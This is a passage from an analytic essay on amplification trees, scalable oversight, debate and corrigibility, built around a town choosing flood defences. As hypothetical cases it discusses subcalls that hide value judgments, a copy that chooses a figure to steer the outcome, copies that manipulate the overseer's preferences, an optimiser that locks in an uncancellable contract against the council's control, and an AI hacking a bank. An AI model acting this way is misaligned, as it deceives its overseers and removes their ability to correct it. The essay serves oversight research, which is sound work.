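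The purpose lies partly in the training designer's instructions, but the designer has never heard of this council. Someone who writes the manual for an emergency call centre intends that callers get help, not that an ambulance go to a particular address tonight. The aim of giving this council the protection it wants arises only when the letter, the pointers to it and the general instructions come together in the tree. This is very close to the system view. If the root reads so little, it seems more accurate to attribute the purpose to the tree than to the root.

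Dai doubted that anyone could write adequate instructions. He found that when he tries to be helpful without taking control, he builds a model of the user, uses it to interpret the request, and then balances the request against the user's values and, above all, the user's control. Much of this, like a translator's skill, depends on knowledge that he can't inspect and can apply only to a whole task. A tree that deals in small pieces would lose these abilities. It could try to relearn them from outside sources, such as books or other people, but Dai thought that learning in large chunks would risk corrupting those people and learning the corrupted version, while small chunks would leave out most of what the tree needs.

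Christiano called this objection reasonable but not decisive. By "corrigible" he means helping as well as one's abilities allow, with no minimum level of ability. Dai acknowledged that he had seriously misunderstood the term. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make money, and it hacks a bank because it doesn't know that this is against the user's morals. Christiano regards this as a failure of competence that is easy enough to avoid. He hopes for a small core of reasoning that never works against the user's control and becomes better at modelling the user and noticing ambiguity as it is amplified.

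If that hope is right, the weak claim could hold even when the root sees very little, because every part of the tree would be trying to serve the user, however clumsily. But that effort would come from the core that every copy shares, not from anything the root in particular did or saw. Dai also doubted that small experiments like Ought's could settle the matter, since he expected clear results only after much more amplification.

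### Armstrong's pigeon

According to Armstrong, whether an AI should kill a pigeon depends on whether the bird is the last male passenger pigeon or a common one in a city with too many pigeons and many famous statues. Similarly, kidnapping someone may be right if they are an escaped prisoner, and surgeons cut people open for good reasons. Even a copy with a plainly good task, such as driving a virtuous person to an important meeting, still needs to know whether it may run over a pigeon on the way.

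Armstrong concludes that a subcall can know it is acting well only if it has either the full context of its role or a full specification of its task that covers every trade-off it might encounter. He thinks both options fail. Giving every copy the full context defeats the point of the scheme, which was to let each copy work safely within its role while only the top agent considered the overall picture. For anything complicated, he says, writing a full specification is as hard as building a friendly AI (one that acts in our interests in almost all circumstances), the very problem amplification was supposed to help with.

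Armstrong had relied mainly on Cotra's summary of the scheme, and one commenter regretted that it doesn't mention corrigibility. The commenter argued that a corrigible copy doesn't need a complete set of values. An AI with slightly wrong values may have a motive to manipulate people into accepting them, while an error about corrigibility would seemingly have to be bigger to have the same effect. The commenter admitted that this advantage might not be real. Armstrong was doubtful because he had repeatedly failed to make a strong form of corrigibility work, for reasons that seemed fundamental to him.

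Another commenter, who had been working with Ought for a few months, liked that HCH divides work into many tasks humans can understand. People could inspect the tasks, see how problems arise, and isolate the moral questions for especially thorough testing, though distillation would make this messier.

Armstrong's demand for *full* context seems too strong. A taxi driver can drive safely without knowing why his passenger is going to a meeting. He relies on a general sense of what people find acceptable, and he can ask if something unusual comes up. Copies of a decent person could do the same, and a copy that works out 300 × 5019 needs no context at all. So a tree may well be able to avoid obvious harm even if some copies don't know what the work is for.

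But the driver's sense of what is acceptable is his own. The more a tree relies on its copies' good sense to keep them harmless, the less of its judgment the root directs. Good sense also isn't enough when two answers are both respectable. A decent person could use a discount rate of either 2% or 5%, and a copy can't tell which one this council would want without knowing something about the council. The commenter from Ought is right that a reader could easily recognise "which discount rate should we use?" as a value judgment, but the root wasn't one of the copies that read the question.

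### Root models that call other models

Developers have recently built systems that look like small amplified trees, mainly because language models perform worse on very long prompts. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) proposes storing the user's prompt as a variable in a programming session instead of putting it directly into the root model's *context window*, the text that a model can read at one time. The root can then write code that searches the prompt, cuts it up and gives pieces to other model calls.

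This is similar to the clerk with the sealed envelope, except that the reason is capacity rather than security, and the root can read any passage it likes. It need not read much, however. When the root finishes, it can write the answer itself or return the contents of a variable. If it returns a variable, it could in principle send the user an answer it hasn't read, in reply to a letter it has mostly not read.

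These trees are usually shallow. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduces the paper's core experiments, notes that the original used a maximum recursion depth of one by default, so the subcalls were ordinary model calls that couldn't make subcalls of their own. At that depth, the formula above gives 100%, which means every subcall's answer goes directly to the root or the root's programming session, with no level in between where a judgment could get lost. A subcall can still make a judgment that it doesn't report.

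The original experiments used models including GPT-5 and Qwen3. On S-NIAH, a test of finding one item in a long text, the models scored close to 100% with or without the recursive scheme. On OOLONG, a much more complex test, the scheme improved their performance significantly. This is good evidence that a root can get better answers by reading less and delegating more. But like the toy tasks in the 2018 amplification paper, these tests can't show whether a subcall would settle an open question as the root would have wanted, because they score answers as right or wrong.

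The reproduction, which used DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also found that models overthought, made redundant subcalls and formatted their output badly, with long delays and a sharp increase in the amount of text they generated. A root that can decide what to delegate doesn't necessarily decide well.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a model that can make a subcall, which opens a new context for a subproblem. When the subcall finishes, the system removes that context, including the reasoning in it, and adds only the answer to the caller's text. The caller therefore can't send the subcall a follow-up question, such as which discount rate it used, as it could in strong HCH. It can send the question to a new subcall, but that subcall can only give the rate it would use itself.

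*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this arrangement as a stack of *frames*, which are separate pieces of text. The running model sees only the top frame, which the paper distinguishes from the complete sequence the model has generated. This distinction matters for unreviewed judgments because a person who reads the complete sequence could find the 5% even though the root couldn't.

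The way developers train such a system might seem to show which of its parts are agents. If they treat the subcalls as a fixed part of the root's surroundings during training, for example, then only the root might seem to be an agent. The recursive language model is a little like this, since the function that calls another model is in the root's programming environment, alongside the variable that holds the user's prompt.

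In the formal model of *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, however, the same predictor with the same parameters writes every frame, and only the text it reads changes. Training it to be a better root also changes how it behaves as a subcall. This is closer to HCH, where every copy is the same person in a different position. The root and the subcalls will share whatever aims the training produces, which helps the weak claim if those aims are good and undermines it throughout the tree at once if they aren't.

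A developer could instead train only the root and freeze the models that it calls. During training, the root would then learn to predict their replies and work around them, as it would with any other part of its environment. But this wouldn't show that the frozen models have no aims. A program that learns chess by playing against the members of a club also treats them as part of its environment, even though they want to win.

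Freezing does affect unreviewed judgments in practice. If a frozen model habitually answers "5%", training can't change the habit. The root could learn to write the rate into its questions, but only if its training rewarded it for getting the rate right. When nobody can score the choice between 2% and 5%, training gives the root no reason to learn to specify the rate.

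## Whether further subcalls can check what the root cannot

The town's engineer can't read 340 answers, but she can ask someone else to. Before writing its advice, the root could use one more subcall to ask, "Did any answer in this tree rest on a value judgment that the council should know about?" A copy with this job, a *checker*, could follow the net-value answer down three levels, find the 5% rate, repeat the calculation at 2% and report that the recommendation reverses. The root could then choose the rate itself.

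The delegation view's best answer to the problem of unreviewed judgments is that the root overseer, who sees very little directly, can have further subcalls check the rest, as a minister has an auditor check the accounts. The difficulty is that these subcalls are also delegates, so their judgments raise the same problem.

### Who checks the checker

Suppose the checker finds the 5%, notices that it matches the town's borrowing rate, and leaves it out of its report as a standard figure. The checker has then used its discretion to decide what counts as a value judgment. The root reads "nothing contentious", which is worse than no report because it gives the root a reason to stop looking. A second checker could review the first, but it would need the same discretion, as would any checker after it.

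Extra checkers help if they fail independently. If each one notices a buried discount rate 70% of the time, three checkers will all miss it only 2.7% of the time. But checkers that are copies of one model probably miss the same things, just as they share habits of reporting. If the model treats market rates as plain facts, every checker will miss the 5% discount rate. Telling the checkers to report anything remotely doubtful would produce false alarms. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers would raise about 17 false alarms in the town's tree and well over 4,000 in a tree of depth eight.

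The regress of checks can stop, as it does among accountants, if each check is easier than the work it covers, so that after a few rounds the root can do the remaining check itself. It would also help to have a checker that knows everything the other copy knew, since the copy could hide nothing from it, or an opponent with a motive to show the root the worst step directly. People who work on amplification have tried all three approaches.

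### When checking is easier than doing

Much of the work in a tree is easier to check than to do. Someone looking for two numbers that multiply to 8,633 may have to try every prime up to 89, but checking the answer "89 and 97" takes only one multiplication. Similarly, if one copy searches for a drainage route that stays within budget and avoids private land, another can check the route by adding up the costs and looking at a map.

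The advantage disappears when the answer is that something doesn't exist. If the copy replies that no route meets the conditions, a checker may have to search for one too. A checker often reports that something is absent as well. For example, "I found no value judgments worth mentioning" is a claim about everything it read.

Checking is also no easier than doing when there is no standard to check against. To decide whether 5% is right, a checker has to work out which rate the council would want, which is the same question the third-level copy faced. But the root only needs to know that a copy chose the rate and that the choice matters. A checker can find out both fairly easily, because "which discount rate should we use?" plainly calls for a choice, and repeating the calculation at 2% takes a minute.

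Such a check depends on the choice appearing somewhere in the text. If the second-level copy had picked 5% without asking anyone, its answer would still have been "92.2", and a checker would have had to work out the rate from the figures. If a copy had biased its estimate of flood damage because it disliked sea walls, the text might contain no evidence of it.

### Knowing what the copy knew

*Informed oversight* is the problem of giving an overseer all the information that the system it oversees has about its own output. In the usual example, an AI rewarded for original art may copy an obscure picture, and a judge with excellent taste may love the copy, because taste doesn't reveal where a picture came from.

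Arbital's entry *Informed oversight* states the problem more exactly. A strong agent B, whose goal is U, oversees a weaker agent A and gives each output y the reward B(y). Suppose B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that A can't predict the errors in B's score. Then, from A's position, earning reward is the same as serving U. According to Arbital, this is hard to achieve even when B is smarter than A. A can still know things about y that B doesn't, as when a painter knows less about art than the judge but knows what was copied.

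The disobedient copy in the flood tree is in the painter's position. It replied "2%" because it wanted the council to build the wall, and it didn't disclose that reason. A checker that reads "2%" sees a respectable discount rate. It may know far more economics than the copy and still not know that the copy chose the rate to get the wall built.

A checker could do better if it saw the copy's working, such as the documents it consulted and the reasoning it wrote down. That would expose a copy that wrote "this should get the wall built". It would help less with a habit stored in a model's weights, because using the habit leaves no record. The root could also refuse every answer that no checker understands, but then it would lose answers that are good for reasons nobody can yet explain, and these may be among the most valuable answers a capable model can give.

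### Christiano's universality condition

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to specify what a checker would need in order to miss nothing. He defines a property called *ascription universality*, which a question-answering system A has, roughly, if A is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation C. In the flood tree, A would be a checker together with its own subcalls, and C would be the copy whose work it checks.

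The definition first needs a way to determine what A and C believe. We can ask A. C may not answer honestly, or at all, so the definition allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from its behaviour. If C plays chess, for instance, we can assume that it is trying to win and infer what it must think of the position.

It then compares the two sets of beliefs from the standpoint of a third party, such as the root. Write 𝔼 for the root's expectations, 𝔼¹ for A's and 𝔼² for C's. Then 𝔼¹ *dominates* 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

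𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Whatever the root learns about what A and C believe, its best estimate of X is the estimate it then expects A to have.

Suppose a copy has studied photographs of an old culvert and ranks its repair first on every list, as if the culvert were 80% likely to fail this winter. The checker puts the chance at 30%. If the checker dominates the copy, the root should settle on 30% after seeing both figures. If the root instead moves up to 45%, it suspects that the copy has noticed something the checker missed, so the checker doesn't dominate the copy. A system is universal if it dominates every computation C in this way when given only slightly more resources than C.

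A universal checker would be very useful to the root. In one of Christiano's examples, C proposes a computer design with a backdoor that an attacker could use. If the backdoor will work, a universal A knows about it. By the same reasoning, if the disobedient copy knows that "2%" will probably get the wall built, the checker knows it too, and the root can ask. Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, reads the condition as a formal version of transparency or honesty, which is roughly what a root needs from its tree.

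Nobody has shown that a practical tree meets the condition. Christiano called the definition preliminary, and thought none of the practical systems he listed was plausibly universal without some further mechanism. He worried most about computation that "just works". For example, a copy might search through thousands of small programs until one predicts past river levels well, then use it to predict the next flood. We would have good reason to trust that program even if nobody could explain it, so a universal checker couldn't dismiss it as opaque and would have to understand everything it implies about the river.

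The condition also depends on whose expectations 𝔼 stands for. Christiano notes that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. He accepts that this limits him to conclusions like "Google engineers believe that their AI serves the user reasonably well", which the user may disagree with. In the town, a checker could completely satisfy the engineer but not the council, which remembers why it turned down a sea wall twenty years ago.

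Universality concerns what the copy believes, and the choice between 2% and 5% is only partly a matter of belief. A universal checker would know that the copy looked up the borrowing rate and never thought about the next generation. It would also know what effect the copy expected the figure to have, and it could know whatever the copy knew about the council's wishes. But how much people thirty years from now ought to count isn't a fact that the copy had and the root lacked. The root would still have to decide that, though it would finally be able to.

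### Reading twenty answers at random

The root can avoid relying on a checker by reading some of the tree itself. If it picks 20 of the 340 subcalls at random, the chance that the decisive one is among them is

20 / 340 = 5.9%

The root would have to read 170 answers to have a 50% chance of finding it, and 323, nearly the whole tree, to have a 95% chance. In the tree of depth eight, reading 20 answers gives the root a chance of about 0.02%.

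An audit is better at revealing what kinds of judgment the tree makes. If 17 of the 340 subcalls weigh values, a random sample of 20 has a 65% chance of including at least one. The root may then realise that its tree is making value judgments, though it probably won't have found the one that decided the advice.

Audits are also more likely to find a habit that recurs across many trees. Suppose the same model advises fifty towns, using a 5% discount rate each time, and an auditor reads 20 answers in each tree. The auditor then has about a 95% chance of seeing the rate at least once. The training designer can then correct the habit for the fifty-first town. But if the auditor first sees the rate in the thirtieth tree, 29 councils may already have chosen their flood defences.

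### Debate as a guide to the disputed step

Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, offers a way to find the decisive step without reading at random. One debater defends the warning system and the other attacks it. The attacker disputes the answer about net value. When the defender lays out how the tree reached that answer, the attacker disputes the figure for the benefits today, and then the 5%. The judge reaches the choice that matters in three steps. In a tree of depth eight with 87,380 subcalls, the judge would follow at most eight steps.

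The judge doesn't have to know where to look, because the attacker, in trying to win, will look on the judge's behalf. The theoretical results are encouraging, though they assume debaters with unlimited computing power. As Barnes and Christiano recount in *Debate update* (2020), the original debate paper showed how a judge with modest resources can supervise any problem in the class PSPACE, whose problems need a reasonable amount of memory but may need an enormous amount of time. They extended this to a larger class, NEXP, in which even writing out the argument for an answer may take impossibly long.

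The extension relies on *cross-examination*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answers to the dispute. In the flood tree, cross-examination would let the attacker ask the second-level copy which rate produced 92.2, instead of asking a new copy which rate it would have used.

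Barnes and Christiano also changed the debate so that the debaters argue about which of two answers is better, because it is often unclear whether a claim is true. That suits a discount rate, which isn't true or false. If the attacker offers 2% and the defender 5%, the judge compares the two and so reviews a value judgment that would otherwise go unreviewed.

However, the attacker will bring up the 5% rate only if it expects the judge to care. If both debaters are copies of a model that regards 5% as a fact about markets, the attacker may argue about the height of the wall instead. Even if it does bring up the rate, a judge who has never seen the council's letter may prefer 5%.

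People who work on debate describe their aim in terms that a defender of the delegation view could adopt. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by FAR.AI, hopes that we can trace every answer we rely on to a context in which a human fully understood why it was right. We would then defer little to the model and would be "just using it as a tool to get there". In a large tree, though, the human judge would understand only the path the debaters took, and would have to trust the rest because nobody objected to it.

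### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The attacker's silence is good evidence only if the attacker would have found any flaw that existed. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules but couldn't fix what they called the *obfuscated arguments* problem, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

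In these cases both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is mistaken. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the judge hears nearly identical exchanges whether or not the argument is flawed.

Their simplest illustration, which they didn't think would trouble debate in practice, uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Everyone knows that it has prime factors, since there are quick tests for that, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater picks a number X of suitable size and argues:

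1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. It has no prime factor greater than X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

At least one of the first two claims is false, but an honest debater can't reliably say which one to attack, because anyone who could would also be able to factor the number, which nobody can do.

In general, the dishonest debater repeatedly picks and argues for claims that are each probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument then almost certainly contains a falsehood, but the debater doesn't know where it is.

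Honest arguments were long and delicate too. Two honest trees from the physics debates each had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. At the ends of the branches, the biggest difference between the two sides was between almost 100% and 96%. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

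They concluded that we can't rely on debaters to find flaws in large arguments. We can trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive unless it contains many flaws. They thought many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument, and that the limitation might apply to amplification as well as debate. So debate may do no better than the 5.9% audit in the cases where the root most needs it to.

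The flood tree is not one of those cases, because the rate is a single step that an attacker will find by going through the calculation. Obfuscated arguments are therefore not an objection to using debate against ordinary unreviewed judgments of this sort, but they are a problem for a root that hopes to treat a lack of objections as a guarantee about everything it hasn't read.

### Prover-estimator debate

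In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had already designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), they addressed obfuscated arguments directly with a protocol that doesn't require the honest side to find the flaw.

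One AI, the *prover*, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives each of them a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim and bets that its probability is too low or too high, and the debate continues on that claim. In simplified form, the prover's reward for the bet is

s × (t − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability, t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and s is +1 if the prover bet that p was too low and −1 if it bet that p was too high.

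In the argument about RSA-2048, suppose that exactly one of the first two claims is false. The estimator can't tell which, so it assigns each a probability of 50%. A bet by the prover on the first claim gains 0.5 if the claim is true and loses 0.5 if it is false. Unless the prover has more information about the factors than the estimator does, its bets gain nothing on average. The estimator avoids accepting a bad argument by reporting its uncertainty accurately, without factoring anything.

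The proof in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* bounds how much the prover can expect to gain after the first round. If the prover's test distinguishes the estimator's probabilities from the true answers by a margin smaller than δ, then the prover's expected gain in each of these rounds is below δ. Over a debate of d rounds, these gains total less than about d × δ, which is small if δ is small.

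The protocol helps honest debaters win only under a *stability* assumption. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the paper by two of its authors, explains this as roughly the requirement that an argument shouldn't hinge on arbitrarily small changes in the estimated probabilities. They say that when an argument is unstable, the protocol may fail to deliver a useful answer, but it remains safe because it still discourages dishonesty.

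A flood plan can easily be unstable. Suppose the estimator gives a probability q that the council would prefer 2%, with 5% as the only alternative. At 2% the sea wall is better than the warning system by 10.8, and at 5% it is worse by 20.9, so the wall is better on average if q is above about 66%. An estimate of 40% clearly favours the warning system, but moving from 65% to 67% reverses the advice, and nobody can estimate a council's wishes that precisely.

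Small errors can also compound over many steps. If the figure for the wall's benefits is the product of 20 estimates, each 2% too low, the result is about a third too low. At a 2% discount rate, the figure would then fall from 134.4 to about 90, which is less than the wall's cost. A copy's dislike of sea walls could decide the outcome this way without any single step looking wrong.

One proposal for making arguments in debate stable is to take a majority vote over several pieces of evidence for each claim. According to *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, this works only if the pieces are independent, and its designers say the protocol can't verify that. (The post's author doesn't work on debate and hadn't had the analysis checked.) If three independent pieces of evidence are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time, but if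 all three come from one source, the majority is still right only 90% of the time. Checkers that are copies of one model have the same problem, and it seems likely to be serious in a tree.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which relies on the new protocol, also assumes good human input, but the human may be simulated. So when the debate comes down to "2% or 5%", the deciding judgment may come from a model that imitates a person. The regress then ends at a delegate whose values the root has to trust without having examined them.

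So far this is mostly theory. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, another talk published by FAR.AI, thinks training with debate can work but might need much more human effort and computing power, which makes it hard to test in advance. One unsolved detail is which answer to reward when both debaters are wrong, so that the model still improves. A root choosing between two flawed flood plans would have the same difficulty.

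### Relying on a judgment and making it

Suppose a checker reports, correctly and for good reasons, that the council would accept every value judgment in the tree. The root is then justified in sending its advice, but this doesn't settle whether the 5% has become part of what the root intends. Similarly, a patient may have excellent reasons to trust her pharmacist, and may know that a second pharmacist reviews every prescription. If the label says "two tablets", she intends to take two tablets, but she didn't choose the filler that holds them together, however carefully both pharmacists considered it.

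A defender of the delegation view has a good argument, because the root wrote the test that the checker applies. If the test is "reject any rate that is unfair to the next generation", the root's standard applies three levels down. The hotel porter who books the limousine doesn't know that his guest is meeting a friend, but a checker who does know can cancel the booking. The plan's constraints then filter the means, as they do when one person fills in their own plan. If a copy had picked an unacceptable rate, the root's test would have removed it, so the outcome depends on what the root wants.

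Christiano makes a related point in discussing universality. Suppose C exploits a predictable flaw in A's reasoning, such as too much optimism about certain plans. If A is universal, it knows about the flaw, so by continuing to reason that way it "in some sense" endorses doing so. Likewise, a root that knows how its tree chooses discount rates and lets it continue has given the method a kind of approval.

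This argument greatly strengthens the weak claim, because it shows how the root's end could govern choices the root never sees. It helps the strong claim much less, because a test usually allows several answers. Rates of 2% and 3% might both count as fair to the next generation, but at 2% the tree recommends the wall, and at 3% the warning system wins by 19.4 to 17.6. The root's test excluded 5%, but a copy chose among the rates that passed, and that choice decided how the town would protect itself.

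Approving a method is also not the same as choosing each result. An editor who trusts her fact-checkers has approved the way they work and can defend an article on that basis. If they let through a date she never read, we would say that she published it and was entitled to, but hardly that she meant to write 1847 rather than 1848. She is responsible for the date because she ran the process, whether or not she ever thought about it.

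What the checker reports to the root therefore matters more to the strong claim than how reliable the checker is. A mediocre checker that leaves a choice to the root supports the claim better than a perfect one that makes the choice itself. If the checker reports only "All judgments acceptable," the root is in the position of Ludwig's investor, who knows that somebody has made choices and is content that they did. If it reports "The tree used 5%, and 2% would reverse the advice," the root can choose the rate itself. If the root then keeps 5%, that rate is as much a part of its plan as if it had written the figure into its first question.

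Another kind of check also helps the weak claim. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes methods that train a model so that honesty is its best policy from mechanisms that catch a model being dishonest while people are using it. The training methods could give every copy a disposition to serve its caller, which the weak claim needs, even in a tree that nobody inspects. But to learn the rate in this tree, the root needs a check on the work in front of it and a report that mentions the rate.

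The root can't receive 340 such reports, so something has to decide which choices to show it and how to describe them. If a checker writes "5%, the standard market rate", the root will usually approve, but if it writes "5%, which counts a flood in thirty years at less than a quarter of its cost", the root may choose a different rate. The root makes the choice in both cases, but the checker's wording influences it considerably.

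## Whether the subcalls shape what the root intends

If a tree is trying to do exactly what its root overseer is trying to do, the tree may have got its aim from the root, or the root may have got its aim from the replies it read. In the same way, a woman who agrees with everything in her newspaper may have picked a paper that shares her opinions or got her opinions from the paper. A match between tree and root supports the delegation view only if the aim came from the root.

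A root asks copies questions because it doesn't know enough to answer alone. Their answers can change what it wants as well as what it believes.

### The king and his ministers

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong compares the root to a king with all-seeing ministers. In his scenario, a human works with many very capable copies on something extremely important, such as a long-term policy. The human can't judge the options unaided, so the copies summarise the evidence and predict where each option would lead. Armstrong thinks they could push the human into any decision by the way they phrase the summaries.

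If the copies coordinate their lies, the human has no defence. But Armstrong is more worried about a case in which the copies neither lie nor plot. If they share a bias and have enough influence over the human, the human will endorse choices that the copies have in effect already made.

Suppose the town's engineer reads about the discount rate and decides to set it herself. At first she favours 2.5%, at which the sea wall is the better project. She then reads four replies, including one about the school roof that needs mending this year and another about how little anyone knows about the weather in thirty years. Each reply raises the rate she favours by 0.1 percentage points, so she settles on 2.9%, just past the point where the warning system becomes the better project. Replies that pushed her in different directions would mostly have cancelled out, but copies of one model tend to push the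 same way. Every sentence she read was true, and she would sincerely say that she chose the rate.

This tree satisfies the strong claim, at least for the rate, because the root considered the choice and made it. Telling the root about every buried judgment would therefore not be enough to show that the tree's aim began with the root.

Armstrong traces the problem to human preferences, which he describes as underdefined, contradictory and easy to manipulate. He suspects there may be no neutral way to summarise, since any summary or prediction might change what the reader wants. Someone who wants to be "fair to the next generation", but has never worked out what that requires, will work it out during the task, in response to whatever she is reading. Armstrong fears that large parts of human value could disappear this way, for example because the root overseer never defined friendship in enough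 detail, or forgot at the key moment that they cared about something else.

People always form their preferences under influence, and an intention can be theirs whatever its origin. The engineer got her ideas about flood defence from teachers and colleagues, but we don't say that her teachers intend her sea walls. However, her teachers aren't also meant to carry out her wishes, as the subcalls are. If a shop assistant talks a customer into wanting the more expensive boots and then sells them to him, the customer gets what he wants, but this is weak evidence that the shop serves its customers.

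### The council's utility function

A root can also ask a subcall for an aim directly. In Wei Dai's example from the 2018 exchange with Christiano and Shah, a root that wants to help asks for a good approximation of the user's *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the user wants it. It then asks which action would maximise expected utility according to that function. The expected utility of an action a is

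EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s, P(s | a) is the chance of s if someone takes the action, and U(s) is the utility of s.

Suppose the engineer does this for the council. One copy writes a function, Û, that subtracts costs from avoided flood damage and discounts both at 5%. A second copy receives Û and looks for the action with the highest score.

The root still intends, *de dicto*, to do whatever the council wants, but the tree pursues Û. The copy that wrote Û chose its content, and the root chose to pass Û on as something to maximise.

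This matters whenever Û might be wrong. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the council would really prefer a rate of 2%, and that asking it would cost 1 in delay. (These figures are again illustrative.) By the standard of Û, the warning system is worth 13.1 if the tree doesn't ask and 12.1 if it does, because nothing the council says can change Û. A copy that treated Û as a guess about the council, as Christiano recommends, would do a different calculation:

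- **Recommend the warning system without asking:** 0.4 × 23.6 + 0.6 × 13.1 = 17.3
- **Ask, then recommend the better project:** 0.4 × 34.4 + 0.6 × 13.1 − 1 = 20.6

A copy that only maximises Û has a reason to limit the council's control. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a newly elected council will cancel the warning system before anyone has spent anything. The expected score falls to 0.8 × 13.1 = 10.5. A contract that the council can't cancel costs 1 more and scores 12.1, so the copy recommends it. The copy treats a change of mind by the council as a risk to guard against, although the council's wishes were the only reason for writing Û.

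Christiano says a copy should notice something has gone wrong if its plan includes making sure a meddlesome human can't stop it. He would be careful even with a question about the fastest way to make the user some toast. It is safer to ask for the pros and cons of each method along with the method itself. He expects this approach to need a bigger tree to reach the same performance.

Dai attributes the root's mistake to incompetence. The root chose the procedure, but it would disown the uncancellable contract if it understood the contract's purpose, so the tree hasn't simply carried out a bad plan of the root's. Christiano doesn't think that a good root guarantees a good tree. He says that a person can be aligned and still carry out a long computation that isn't, and that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned. He hopes to show round by round that amplification preserves alignment,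 perhaps by requiring something stronger than alignment at each round or by changing how amplification works.

### An aim that every copy shares

The stronger requirement he has in mind is corrigibility. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano uses the word for a broad disposition to help people find and correct mistakes in their AI, stay informed about what it is doing, clarify their own preferences and remain in effective control. A minister who nudges the king, even towards a good policy, fails this standard.

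Christiano thinks this disposition needs no special mechanism. A copy that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences will switch off when the overseer presses the off button, because the overseer wants it to. It doesn't need an accurate model of human values to predict that people object to lies. He also thinks it is easier to recognise whether a plan would mislead someone than to devise a plan to mislead them.

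His main claim is that corrigibility has a broad *basin of attraction*, meaning that systems which start near it tend to move closer. Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences persists. A corrigible agent instead wants successors that share the overseer's preferences, and even if it understands those preferences slightly wrong, it knows that the overseer would want a better approximation. Similarly, a tree's values may drift as it grows more powerful, but it should keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift is large enough to destroy its corrigibility.

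A simple model shows what the claim would buy. Let e be the gap between the discount rate that the copies use and the one the overseer wants. Each round of training adds a new error d, and the copies correct a fraction c of the gap they inherit:

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)eₙ + d

If each round adds an error d of 0.5 percentage points and the copies correct nothing, they are 5 points off after ten rounds. If they correct a fraction c of the inherited gap each round, and c is one half, the gap never exceeds d / c, or 1 point. Christiano compares such systems to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, whereas many pessimists picture them on a balance beam. He calls his argument "not at all formal" and admits that a mind would still not recover from some small changes.

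In this model the overseer's preferred rate is fixed. If the replies move the engineer's preference from 2.5% to 2.9%, corrigible copies will move toward 2.9%, and the gap will shrink even as the tree moves away from what she originally wanted. Christiano can answer that corrigible copies help people clarify their preferences, so they would notice the effect of their summaries and warn her. This seems right for a copy that is steering her on purpose, but less convincing for a bias the copies don't know they have. Armstrong also doubts that corrigibility can help at all where human values contradict each other.

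Corrigibility can also fail to take hold in the first place:

- **The person at the top may not be corrigible.** The copies are supposed to learn the disposition from a human who keeps the user in control. A commenter who explained Christiano's idea to Armstrong conceded that it won't work if the human is, for example, a religious fanatic.
- **A copy may be corrigible only as a means.** If it defers to the root because it thinks they share long-term goals, Christiano warns that even a slight divergence could turn them into adversaries. The copy that answered "2%" to get the wall built was deferential until it saw something better to do.
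- **Trainers can't score motives.** Another critic noted that the case for a basin would be easy to accept if we had a perfect meter for corrigibility. But we have no reliable way to measure why a system did something.
- **Each round changes the job.** Armstrong accepts that some process could keep copies aligned on the tasks and options they already have. Amplification, however, gives them new tasks and more options each time, and he regards alignment on those as a different and much harder problem.

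*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* distinguishes Christiano's idea from an original version of corrigibility, which has no basin around corrigibility itself but gives engineers the chance to keep improving the AI's *other* properties. In Christiano's version, corrigibility results from how the agent relates to its overseer, for instance because it mainly wants the overseer's approval of each action. A copy could then win approval by changing what the root approves of. Christiano responds by having the copy predict what the overseer would say if asked about the action beforehand. If the copy is considering a summary *because* it is manipulative, the overseer would plainly object.

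Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Christiano credits with introducing the concept of corrigibility, doubts that anyone should rely on a form of it too complicated to formalise and check. He worries that a system might seem corrigible while it is weaker than a human, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano expects corrigibility to be part of how the system reasons at every step, rather than an explicit principle it consults. But he grants that a learned disposition can fail in unfamiliar situations and so can't be the only protection against such failures.

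Even if he is right about the basin, the basin supports the weak claim because training gave every copy the same disposition, not because of the root's position in the tree.

### Whether anything selects for bad aims

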